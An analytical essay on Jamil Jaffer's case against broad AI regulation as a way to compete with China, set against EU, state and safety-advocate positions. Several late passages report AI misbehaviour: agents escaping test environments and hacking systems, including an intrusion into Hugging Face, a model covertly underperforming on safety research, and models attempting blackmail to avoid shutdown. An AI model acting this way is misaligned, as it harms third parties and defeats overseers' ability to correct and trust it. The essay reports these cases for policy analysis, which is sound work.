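# Jamil Jaffer's case for innovation-friendly AI policy as a way to compete with China

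## Why Jaffer thinks innovation decides the contest with China

Jamil N. Jaffer is an American national-security lawyer and the founder of the National Security Institute (NSI), a policy center at George Mason University's law school. In papers and testimony from 2023 and 2024, he argued that the United States should hold off on broad regulation of artificial intelligence because rules that slow American companies would help China. He therefore disagrees with AI-safety advocates, who believe that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that its developers should face binding safety duties.

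Jaffer's case starts from China and comes to AI regulation late. *National Security Challenges*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on January 18, 2024, devotes less than two of its eighteen pages to AI itself. The rest concerns Chinese industrial policy, research budgets, visas, investment and antitrust law. Jaffer had made most of the same points six months earlier in *Addressing the National Security Threat of Chinese Technological Innovation*, written for NSI, and he copied long passages from it word for word into the testimony.

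### Career and interests

Jaffer has spent much of his career working on law and intelligence policy. According to a biography from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, he was counsel in the Justice Department's National Security Division, associate counsel to President George W. Bush, senior counsel to the House Intelligence Committee, and chief counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. From 2015 to 2021 he was an executive at IronNet, a cybersecurity company whose co-chief executive, Keith Alexander, had directed the National Security Agency.

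He also works for an investor in the industry he writes about. In the first footnote of his testimony, Jaffer disclosed that he was a venture partner at Paladin Capital Group and said he was testifying in a personal capacity. He was still a venture partner in the summer of 2026, according to the Center for the National Interest's podcast *The Cost of Second Place in the AI Race (w/ Jamil Jaffer)*. His page on Paladin's website, *Jamil Jaffer*, also gives him the title of chief strategy officer. Paladin invests in cybersecurity, AI and defense technology for commercial and government customers. It has backed more than 90 companies since 2008, according to its August 2026 press release, *Paladin Capital Names Longtime Strategic Advisors as Managing Directors*.

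Tax breaks for startups, cheap capital for technology companies and fewer regulatory duties would all help a firm like that. Some of his narrower requests might help too. Jaffer asks for incentives to produce critical minerals, and his undated Federalist Society biography lists him as an adviser to a cobalt producer. But he also wants limits on American investment in China, which would close a market to investors. His interest is a reason to check his evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence wrong.

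### The argument and its evidence

The reasoning runs in four steps:

1. China is the main threat to American national security.
2. Technology, and AI above all, will decide the rivalry between the two countries.
3. American innovation comes mostly from private companies.
4. Regulation that slows those companies therefore weakens national security.

To support his claim about China, Jaffer cites its persecution of the Uyghurs, which two successive US administrations judged to be genocide; its threats against Taiwan; its intrusions into American critical infrastructure; its export of surveillance technology; and its growing ties with Russia, Iran and North Korea. He also quotes the Biden administration's 2022 security strategy, which describes China as the only competitor that both wants to remake the international order and is gaining the means to do so. This evidence shows China's hostility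 and reach, but Jaffer doesn't compare China with other dangers. Still, his ranking of China above them was close to official policy when he wrote, and his dispute with AI-safety advocates depends little on it.

Jaffer's evidence on technology mostly concerns China's ambitions. Under Made in China 2025, an industrial program Beijing issued in 2015, China aims to make major breakthroughs and set global standards by 2035, and to lead the world in manufacturing and innovation by 2049. In 2017 it added a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Jaffer stresses that the AI plan came years before generative AI reached the public, and before Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act in 2020.

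Jaffer counts eight channels through which China acquires foreign technology, including theft, forced transfer as a condition of entering the Chinese market, compulsory joint ventures, purchases of companies in bankruptcy, and talent programs that recruit foreign researchers. He also cites loans and subsidies worth well over a trillion dollars.

Two of these claims have weaker support than the others. The passages Jaffer quotes to support the trillion-dollar figure describe the favors that Huawei and former state-owned firms receive, but they contain no total, and he doesn't say what period the figure covers or how much of it went to AI. His description of the theft as the greatest transfer of wealth in history comes from Alexander, who repeated it to Congress in 2017 while he was running IronNet with Jaffer on his staff. These weaknesses leave the scale of the theft and the subsidies uncertain,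 but they don't cast doubt on the existence of either, which Jaffer documents from US government reports.

The larger gap in Jaffer's argument is his assumption, a common one in Washington, that AI will settle the competition with China. His evidence supports the claim that China is competing hard in AI. He writes that Beijing "recognizes" that whichever nation dominates the technology revolution will probably win the wider contest, and then he reasons as if Beijing were right. But Beijing's belief is mainly evidence of what China will do. Alliances, industrial capacity and raw materials could matter as much, and Jaffer gives all of them weight elsewhere. He concludes that no single nation or existing bloc is likely to beat China alone, and he warns about Chinese control of critical minerals.

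The evidence of theft also complicates Jaffer's call for speed. If China advances largely by taking American technology and building on it, then a faster American laboratory is a more valuable target, and its lead depends on keeping secrets as well as making discoveries. Jaffer calls for incentives to strengthen cybersecurity and protect intellectual property, but he doesn't consider how much of a lead gained through speed would survive without them.

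Jaffer's argument about private companies is better supported. According to the figures he cites, private money pays for 70% of American research and development, and seven of the ten largest spenders, including the top five, are technology companies. The figures come from a 2022 congressional fact sheet and a 2021 Nasdaq article, so they predate the generative AI boom, and they cover research of every kind. Private spending on AI since then has probably strengthened his argument.

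Still, shares of spending don't measure shares of invention. According to a Council on Foreign Relations report that Jaffer quotes, nearly a third of patented American inventions since the start of the 2010s relied on federally funded science. He takes this as a reason to increase that funding. It also means that the companies he wants to protect depend on publicly funded research.

The fourth step, on regulation, is nearly a truism as worded: if technology decides the contest and companies produce the technology, then whatever slows the companies does harm. The harder task is to show that a given rule would slow them enough to matter. Jaffer's main evidence is a comparison with Europe, whose rules he blames for its weaker economic record.

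Jaffer's most concrete case is the federal environmental review of new chip factories. Congress subsidized these factories in 2022, which made them subject to review. According to an analysis he cites by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, full impact statements took an average of four and a half years between 2013 and 2018, and each year of delay could add about $1 billion to Intel's planned $20 billion investment in Ohio. This is a good example of a domestic rule obstructing a strategic industry, but it concerns building permits. Jaffer's evidence doesn't show whether requiring developers to test an AI model before release would delay it by days or months.

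### A program of state support

None of this makes Jaffer an advocate of small government. He wants Washington to spend more, and to intervene in several markets.

Jaffer first asks for research money, especially money Congress has already promised. Besides subsidizing chips, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $174 billion over five years for science agencies, training and research, but did not appropriate it. In the 2023 paper, he cites reports that research agencies were nearly $3 billion short of their authorized level that year, and that a $10 billion plan for regional technology hubs had received 5% of its funding. He argues that government money matters most in basic science because the commercial uses are often too distant to attract private investors.

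Jaffer wants tax and other economic incentives for companies in seven fields, including quantum computing, semiconductors, and AI. The AI incentives would extend to tools that improve the "trust, safety, and security" of AI systems, so he would use financial incentives to promote safety before requiring it.

His immigration proposals are just as interventionist. The United States trains foreign students in science and engineering and then sends most of them home to start their businesses, which Jaffer thinks helps competitors. He supports a list of reforms that includes at least 50% more H-1B visas (temporary work visas that the government allots to skilled foreigners by lottery), an end to the caps on employment-based permanent residence, and a visa for startup founders. Applicants would face strict vetting for espionage and theft of intellectual property.

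Jaffer accepts restrictions aimed at China. American law on inbound investment treats a Chinese buyer like a buyer from any other country, and he wants the government to do more to identify and limit strategic Chinese purchases. He also worries about US investment in Chinese AI companies. US investors took part in 401 deals with these companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of the total. The deals raised $40.2 billion from all participants, though nobody knows how much of that came from US investors.

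Jaffer's remedy for those outflows changed between the two texts. In July 2023 he wanted Congress to pass a law limiting such investment in AI and other critical industries, and to press the White House to act in the meantime. The White House issued an executive order on the subject that August. By January 2024 he put voluntary restraint by investors first, further incentives second and legal bars last. Where government did need to bar investment or technology exports, he asked for "clear rules of the road." He gives no reason for the shift. His firm, Paladin Capital Group, also took a voluntary approach. In March 2024 it led a group of investors in a public pledge, which it announced in *Paladin Leads a Coalition of Investors to Publicly Commit to Safe Investing*.

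### Carrots, sticks and antitrust

*The Technology Dilemma* most clearly explains how this fits with Jaffer's opposition to regulation at home. He wrote the essay for the Reagan Institute in or after June 2022, addressing fellow conservatives. He argues that government should first try "the carrot, not the stick." It should fund basic research and offer long-term contracts and financing, while leaving the market to pick winners. Any necessary penalties should apply to everyone consistently. He cites Ronald Reagan's support for the defense and telecommunications industries as a precedent.

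In the testimony, Jaffer adds a practical reason. Companies that must act against their financial interest will obey the letter of a rule and look for ways around it, so incentives work better than commands. This applies equally to a ban on investing in Chinese AI, which he is prepared to accept. He probably makes this exception because a bar on capital or chips for China is meant to weaken a rival, whereas a duty on American developers, in his view, weakens only the United States. That holds as long as the duty gives the United States nothing of value in return, but AI-safety advocates would argue that it does.

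Jaffer's promise not to pick winners also needs some qualification, because he leaves the choice of firms to the market but names the industries that deserve support. He wants incentives to reach companies that can grow fast enough to match China's national champions, the firms that Beijing backs to dominate a market.

Jaffer disagrees with antitrust reformers mainly about company size. In 2021 senators introduced two bills, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and the Open App Markets Act, to restrain the largest technology platforms. Jaffer objects that the bills single out a handful of companies for their scale and type of business. He says existing law already deals with real abuses through the consumer welfare standard, under which courts ask whether conduct harms consumers, for instance through higher prices, and do not penalize size alone. He also fears that founders and investors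 would conclude that Congress may write a law to restrain a startup that becomes too successful, while Chinese competitors, with their subsidies and stolen technology, would face no such restraint.

Jaffer also objects to the bills on security grounds. He argues that they could force American companies to give foreign competitors deep access to their hardware and software, bypassing the usual security controls. In the Reagan Institute essay, he names Chinese and Russian companies among those that might benefit.

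Jaffer's argument about scale follows from his premises, since several smaller companies could not easily replace one that spends tens of billions on research. Antitrust advocates, however, argue that dominant firms can stifle the startups he also counts on. He partly concedes this, writing in the essay that technology companies "are not innocent actors" and that government should root out genuinely anticompetitive conduct. But his claims that existing law is adequate and that forced access would be dangerous are legal and technical, and the support he cites for them consists of opinion pieces, most of which he co-wrote.

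Jaffer consistently asks for proof of bad behavior before government restrains a successful company. He applies a similar test to AI. He wants Congress to look for a demonstrable market failure, meaning a harm that private incentives leave unaddressed, and to try voluntary industry standards before binding rules.

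## His objection to European rules and what he would do instead

In his January 2024 testimony, Jaffer makes two complaints about European technology law. First, he says the European Union's rules keep American companies out of its market and divide allies who should be facing China together. Second, he attributes American innovation to the absence of such rules and warns that copying them would slow it. These complaints need different evidence, because a law could treat American firms unfairly in Europe and still do little harm if Congress passed an even-handed version at home.

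He objects to four laws in particular. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The Digital Markets Act restrains the largest platforms, for example by stopping them from favoring their own products, and the Digital Services Act sets duties for handling illegal content online. The EU AI Act sets duties by level of risk, with further duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Only the AI Act is mainly about AI, and Jaffer criticized it before it was final, relying on a May 2023 CNBC report about a draft in the European Parliament.

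### Whether the rules single out American companies

Jaffer told the Senate that Europe designed its rules to limit competition. He cites Andreas Schwab, the German legislator who was to steer the Digital Markets Act through the European Parliament, as saying in 2021 that the act should focus on the five largest American technology companies. He also cites a $1.3 billion privacy fine against Meta and a letter in which 47 members of Congress complained that EU policy discriminated against American firms.

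Schwab's remark is the best of this evidence, since he helped to shape the law. The fine doesn't show that a European company would have been punished less for the same conduct, and the letter is an allegation. In his 2023 paper, Jaffer conceded that the two digital acts appear even-handed, but he also wrote that Europe's policies left Chinese competitors untouched. Two months later, the European Commission named the first six companies that would face the Digital Markets Act's special duties. Five were American, which fits his claim about who bears the burden, though Americans own most of the largest platforms. The sixth was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

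Others in Washington share the complaint. *Written Testimony to the House Judiciary Committee* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, adds that Europe's laws encourage copycat rules elsewhere. But Gorman (2023), testifying to a congressional commission on China, saw the same laws as "fertile ground" for a closer partnership. Europe applies its rules to companies regardless of their home country, and she thought the United States should do the same with a federal privacy law. She added that Europeans were starting to recognize the limits of neutrality.

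Jaffer dislikes that neutrality in American investment law. He wants allies to treat one another's companies better than they treat China's. That is a coherent aim for security policy, but it doesn't help a legislator decide whether a particular privacy or safety rule is worth having. None of his evidence of discrimination concerns the AI Act.

### What the comparison with Europe can show

Jaffer's second complaint matters more for American AI policy. He says "the very lack of such efforts" has made the United States more innovative than Europe, and he points to economic growth, successful companies and technology that serves national security.

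Jaffer's sources for this are thin. On growth, he cites a 2020 chapter from the Global Antitrust Institute, which belongs to the same law school as his own institute. The chapter's author calls growth an imperfect metric. Jaffer also cites International Monetary Fund figures for output per person in current dollars, which measure the level of income rather than its growth and move with the exchange rate. On companies, he relies on the same chapter and a 2020 ranking by consultants. The broad picture is still right, since the United States has far more leading technology companies than Europe.

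The timing is a bigger problem. Jaffer wrote in 2023 that the United States had been ahead for at least five decades, but the GDPR took effect in 2018, the two digital acts became law in 2022, and the AI Act followed in 2024. These laws can't have caused a gap that opened so long before them. Jaffer could plausibly reply that they come from an older European habit of heavy regulation, but he would then need evidence about that habit, and such evidence would do little to help Congress judge the effect of a rule on AI testing.

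In his testimony, Jaffer credits American research spending, venture and growth capital, and a highly skilled workforce, as well as a permissive legal environment. His case for immigration reform also assumes that foreign talent matters a great deal. Yet he explains Europe's results almost entirely by its regulation.

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford bases her reply on these other causes, arguing that American companies succeeded because of deeper features of the country's legal and technological system, which Europe has failed to reproduce. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) lists fragmented digital and capital markets and punitive bankruptcy laws among Europe's weaknesses. Each gives a startup a reason to stay small or leave. A company in a fragmented market must adapt to new rules and customers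 at every border, often before it can raise enough money to do so, and harsh bankruptcy law leaves founders worse off if they fail.

Bradford's argument refutes the claim that lighter regulation alone explains the American lead. It defends European rules less well, because regulation could still be one of several causes. The Tribune piece acknowledges that the Draghi report, a review of European competitiveness, identified onerous regulation as an obstacle to innovation. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), from CERRE, a European research center on regulation, concludes that rules can help or hinder innovation, depending on their design and the circumstances of their adoption. That is probably the most defensible conclusion, though it doesn't give either side a general rule.

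Comparing America with Europe shows that a country can lead in technology without European-style rules, and that strict rules don't by themselves produce leading companies. But the two economies differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of any one law. Causation may even run the other way, because Europe has few technology giants and its politicians therefore lose little at home by restraining them. A better study would compare companies that a law covered with similar companies that it didn't, before and after it took effect, but Jaffer cites no such study.

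### When Jaffer would regulate

Jaffer would accept some AI regulation on traditional grounds, such as a demonstrable market failure. His 2023 paper proposes that officials first identify a possible need, then assess whether regulation is necessary, and then promote voluntary frameworks. Binding rules should come last and build on those frameworks.

Jaffer doesn't say how long the voluntary stage should last or what would count as its failure, so it could continue indefinitely. He also doesn't define "demonstrable", which could mean showing that companies lack sufficient reason to prevent a harm, or waiting until the harm has happened.

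Jaffer seems to set a high bar for AI regulation. He cites President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as an example of burdens likely to have a regulatory impact. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. Jaffer doesn't specify which of its many provisions he opposed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

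Jaffer would model a voluntary framework on the Cybersecurity Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, developed with industry. Private companies may use as much of it as they like. Jaffer wants the companies, innovators and investors closest to AI to draft similar practices. They know the technology best, and they can revise a framework faster than Congress can amend a statute. But they would also pay for whatever the framework recommends, so they have a reason to leave out expensive measures.

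Jaffer suggests that Congress start with safe harbors, which give legal protection to companies that follow specified practices. He doesn't say which lawsuits or penalties they would block. This omission matters because a safe harbor helps only companies that would otherwise face legal risk, so it can supplement liability but not replace it.

Jaffer would offer tax incentives for safety tools and deny government funds to companies that build advanced capabilities in rival nations. Washington could also attach safety conditions to its spending by buying only models whose developers had run certain tests. This standard would influence only companies that want federal contracts.

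### The investors' pledge

Investors could also ask for safety measures as a condition of funding. Jaffer's firm, Paladin Capital Group, has promoted this approach since 2024 through its *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, a list of 14 commitments. Signatories promise to ensure that their companies test AI models robustly, look for "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities," and adopt industry practices such as NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The document also refers to a "new duty of care" for AI, which covers risks to society and national security.

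Eight investors first joined Paladin, according to Startups Magazine (2024), among them Shield Capital, Ballistic Ventures and America's Frontier Fund. Four more followed by July 2024, including the NATO Innovation Fund. By August 2026 the list had 21 names, counting Paladin, many of them specialists in security and defense. It includes no developers of frontier models and none of the large technology companies that finance them, so it has little direct bearing on the systems that most worry AI-safety advocates.

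The pledge is also weak on enforcement. It covers only new investments in which the signatory takes the lead, and signatories promise their "best efforts" to achieve its goals "if at all possible." It creates no body to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Portfolio companies can choose their own methods.

An individual investor can still give the commitments some force, because the text allows signatories to write them into investment contracts or pursue them through a company's board. A startup that needs money may well agree to a test it would otherwise skip. But the investor decides whether to insist, and it shares in the profit from a faster release.

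### One safety test under three arrangements

Some invented figures show how these arrangements might change a developer's decision. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would let criminals disrupt hospitals and banks, causing $5 billion in damage. A test costing $10 million, including the cost of delaying the release, would find the flaw, and the developer could then fix it cheaply.

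The expected damage is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, so society gains $40 million from the $10 million test. But the developer wouldn't bear all the damage. If lost business and legal claims would cost it $500 million, its own expected loss is only $5 million. That is less than the test costs, so on financial grounds the developer skips it.

A voluntary framework that recommends the test might change those figures, but only indirectly, if customers or investors rewarded compliance with more than $5 million or if shared methods cut the cost of the test by more than half. Voluntary action also works well when the developer bears more of the harm. In this example, the developer would test unprompted if it expected to pay more than $1 billion of the $5 billion.

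A safe harbor could persuade the developer to run the test if it also shielded the developer from lawsuits over flaws the test can't find, and if that protection were worth more than $5 million. If courts rarely held developers liable, the protection would be worth much less, and the developer would still skip the test. But under a generous safe harbor, victims of the remaining flaws would lose their claims, and companies could be rewarded for running a test that had become obsolete.

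The effect of a legal duty depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught. A guaranteed fine of $1 million wouldn't close the gap, although a company might obey for other reasons. A 2% chance of a $300 million fine would close it, because it adds $6 million to the expected cost of skipping the test. But a duty can also waste money. If the chance of the flaw were 1 in 10,000, the law would require the developer to spend $10 million to prevent $500,000 in expected damage.

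The example describes a market failure, so it arguably meets Jaffer's test. The hospitals and banks have no contract with the developer but bear most of the cost. This incentive problem exists before any disaster, so officials could demonstrate it without waiting for one. They would struggle to demonstrate the 1%, which is where Jaffer and AI-safety advocates disagree most.

AI models have already harmed a company other than their developer. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI said its own models were responsible for an intrusion in a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They had been running with their cyber safeguards off for an internal evaluation, according to a note that the Center for the National Interest added to its podcast with Jaffer. He discussed the incident in the episode, which he recorded before OpenAI's statement. One intrusion doesn't prove a market failure,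 because Hugging Face can seek compensation and OpenAI has a reputation to protect. Those remedies would work less well for thousands of victims who couldn't trace their losses to a particular model.

### The law in December 2026

Governments have not waited for the voluntary stage to finish. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, as in the example above.

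The Commission may soon use those powers. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

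TeachPrivacy, a privacy-law blog, quotes a New York Times report that EU policymakers were moving to scale back and simplify their AI and privacy rules because they worried that overregulation was stifling growth. This gives Jaffer's view some support from within Europe, though it is evidence of officials' concerns and doesn't measure the rules' economic effects. The blog itself predicts that deregulation would reduce useful innovation.

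In the United States, states have regulated frontier AI before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026 in *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, which no other state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

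These state laws are narrower than the European rules Jaffer attacked. They let a developer write its own safety framework but require it to publish that framework, which is fairly close to his idea of regulation that builds on voluntary practice. A supporter could present them as the next step in his sequence. An opponent could answer that nobody first showed that voluntary practice had failed, and that different deadlines and audits across several states could together impose the kind of burden he warned about.

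Some in Washington want one federal law to preempt, or override, state AI laws, but Congress has so far declined to pass one. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a later attempt to pass a similar ban through a defense bill also failed (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that targeted state regulation and used federal funding as pressure (The National Law Review, *The Politics of AI Regulation*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework that urges Congress to adopt a federal rulebook but doesn't change the law (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026).

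In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would create a national framework. Andy Jung (2026) judged in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that no such bill could pass without bipartisan compromise. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by December 4. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

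People who share a concern for national security can still disagree about how strict a federal AI law should be. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress rather than the states should control AI because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Their premise is close to Jaffer's, but they use it to call for decisive federal action now. Jaffer doesn't appear to have taken a position in print on preemption or on the three state laws.

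## His dispute with AI-safety advocates over the danger

Jaffer's preference for voluntary measures depends partly on how much harm AI could do, and he has written very little about that. In his January 2024 Senate testimony, he addressed warnings of severe harm in one sentence, writing that "key claims" were so "overwrought and lacking in substance" that they undermined their own credibility, or had turned out to be inaccurate.

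His footnotes name two targets of his criticism. The first is a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. Its signers, who include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, call for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The second is a story from the same spring about a military drone that turned on its operator in a simulation. The Air Force officer who told the story later said that nobody had run such a simulation.

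Jaffer was right that the drone story was false, but that isn't evidence against the extinction statement, which is about the future. His complaint that the statement lacks substance is stronger, since it gives no probability, date or account of how AI would kill everyone. But some of its signers had argued those points at length elsewhere, and Jaffer doesn't answer their arguments.

Jaffer's wording changed slightly between July 2023 and January 2024. In the July paper, he called only "some claims" overwrought and said that others about machine behavior had proved "wildly inaccurate." By January, he was calling "key" claims overwrought and had dropped "wildly." In July 2024, he made the same criticism before the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, and applied it to comparisons of AI with pathogens and nuclear weapons.

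Many people in Washington agreed with him. Policymakers tended to see such fears as overblown and speculative, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, and at the 2025 AI summit in Paris they moved away from the subject. The Center for Strategic and International Studies published a longer dismissal. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* compares AI to the population bomb, peak oil and other predicted catastrophes that never came. It also cites a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, which it counts as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years, but a government that had believed the pundit would still have been better prepared.

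### What Jaffer means by safety

Jaffer takes many of AI's other dangers seriously. In statements from 2023 and 2024, he accepts that AI systems can be biased or unreliable and can expose personal data, and that people can misuse them. He wants developers to build in safety from the start and humans to make decisions about lethal force. His usual phrase for this is "trust, safety, and security."

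The phrase mostly covers faulty tools and users with bad intentions. AI-safety advocates worry about those too, but many worry more about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal its developers never intended and they can't correct it or shut it down. Jaffer's measures do less about that. Good security stops a Chinese spy from stealing a model, but it doesn't change how the model behaves for its rightful owner. Tests for bias and accuracy catch faults that appear during testing, but a capable model might behave differently afterward. A human who must approve every strike still depends on the system for honest information.

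The two sides overlap somewhat. The investors' pledge that Jaffer's firm promotes calls for startups to test for dangerous emergent capabilities, which could include the ability to deceive testers. But Jaffer's own papers don't develop the idea.

Jaffer takes some threats seriously before they have caused harm. In the 2023 paper he called the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption "a very real problem," although no quantum computer had yet broken the encryption in everyday use. Mathematicians already knew the algorithm such a machine would run, so they could explain how the harm would happen and which systems it would affect. Perhaps Jaffer wants an equally concrete account from AI-safety advocates. That would be a reasonable demand, and more precise than his charge that their claims are overwrought.

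### The advocates' case

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the Senate such an account in 2023, though a less exact one. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), nobody knows the internal principles by which large language models work. Their abilities are improving very fast, and many researchers expect artificial general intelligence, which might exceed humans in every way that matters. The prospect attracts huge investment, and more will come as the goal gets closer. Yet nobody knows how to control such a system, so building it could cause catastrophes, up to and including human extinction.

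Developers train a model by rewarding good behavior, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. The model may learn a goal that produces good behavior in training but leads somewhere else later. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal might resist correction, even though nobody designed it to.

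If people could permanently lose control of AI, Jaffer's approach of starting with voluntary practices and adding binding rules later has a problem. It relies on trial and error, which suits harms that a country can survive and fix. With a permanent loss of control, the best evidence of a market failure would be the disaster itself, and by then it would be too late to write the rules.

Most of the harm would also fall on people outside the company. Liability can't fully correct for this, because shareholders lose nothing more once the damages exceed what the company is worth.

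Jaffer takes his model for voluntary standards from cybersecurity, his own field, but its record is a discouraging precedent. Responding to a White House executive order on AI in June 2026, Megan Stifel said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* that misaligned incentives had left the economy dependent on insecure technologies. Hacked companies can usually recover, but an industry with the same incentives and a more dangerous product might cause harm that can't be undone.

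The obvious reply is that this reasoning could justify almost any rule, because a large enough harm can outweigh the rule's drawbacks, however unlikely the harm is. So the advocates need to show that the chance of harm is more than remote and that their proposed rule would reduce it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a better skeptical case than Jaffer's. In a 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that people can control it without first ensuring that it shares their aims. If they are right, society will have time to learn from smaller failures, as Jaffer's sequence requires.

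### From incident reports to a pause

People who want binding duties disagree about which ones, and Jaffer's objection applies more to some duties than to others. The mildest proposals would require companies to report what goes wrong. Murdick and Vogel (2025), in *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*, compare this to the flight recorder that lets investigators work out why a plane crashed. People can see the value of such a record without believing that AI could cause extinction. When the piece appeared, Murdick ran the Georgetown research center whose figures Jaffer uses on American investment in Chinese AI.

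Jaffer's objection is weakest against incident reporting. Filing a report after an incident takes little time from product development, and a collection of reports could supply the evidence of market failure that he asks for. He might still resist a legal duty to report, since his list of harmful burdens included the Biden order that required developers to report their safety tests.

Licensing is harder to defend. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, Transformer reported in December 2026. Officials who can't reliably tell a safe model from a dangerous one would either approve nearly everything or hold back useful products. Approval at release can also come too late. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) argued that testing public products misses risks that emerge inside laboratories, and the OpenAI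 models that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation.

Others want to halt further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five companies in November 2026 to block it. A halt would impose large and immediate costs, so justifying one requires much stronger evidence of danger than justifying a reporting rule. Jaffer's demand for proof is therefore most persuasive against a halt. Proposals to slow development without stopping it require more evidence than a reporting rule but less than a halt.

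A critic can also share Jaffer's doubts about extinction but reject his conclusion. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls existential risks "speculative" and accuses AI companies and AI-safety organizations of using them, along with a supposed arms race, to replace established safety methods with vaguer ones. The paper warns that this lowers safety thresholds for military AI. On this view, governments should respond to exaggerated claims with stricter conventional engineering requirements, which they could impose without settling whether AI might kill everyone.

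### What tests and experience have shown

Most of the useful evidence appeared after Jaffer made his statements in 2023 and 2024, and he doesn't appear to have revised them in print. When the Center for the National Interest introduced its 2026 podcast with him, it listed Chinese models, security and the speed of regulation as topics, but not extinction.

One good experiment supports his skepticism about the risk from pathogens. A common fear is that AI will let amateurs make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a biology quiz because laboratory work requires practical skill that written advice may not supply.

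But a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and it gives little evidence about what AI could do for a trained biologist. The models also date from mid-2025. In September 2026 Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it was treating the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. These are a company's judgments about risk and don't overturn the trial, but they make it unsafe to apply its result to current models.

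Cyberattacks gave officials a more immediate reason to worry. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model and withheld it from the general public. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that major companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. The Trump administration then showed interest in restraining AI risks. It had previously favored limited intervention until evidence showed that existing law was inadequate, according to a May 2026 article in Lawfare. That position is close to Jaffer's own test. Mythos is a case of possible misuse, a danger he acknowledges. It also supports his argument in one respect, because Anthropic held the model back though no law required it to.

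OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This is much milder than trying to escape or seize power, but it weakens the hope that developers can rely on control while they work out the remaining problems, because control requires them to notice when a model stops cooperating. Hinton has pointed to behavior closer to resistance, in which models tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

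### What experts believe

The figures people quote for the chance of extinction are personal estimates, and none of these experiments measures it. In July 2025 Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20% within 20 years, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, was more optimistic. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk.

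If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's 20% over 20 years would come to about 10.6% over ten. That is close to Hubinger's figure, but Hubinger was estimating extinction, a narrower outcome than catastrophic harm. Neither man could check his number against past cases, because there aren't any. Laboratory staff know the technology well, but people who already fear AI are more likely to choose careers in AI safety, so safety researchers' estimates may be higher than those of equally informed colleagues.

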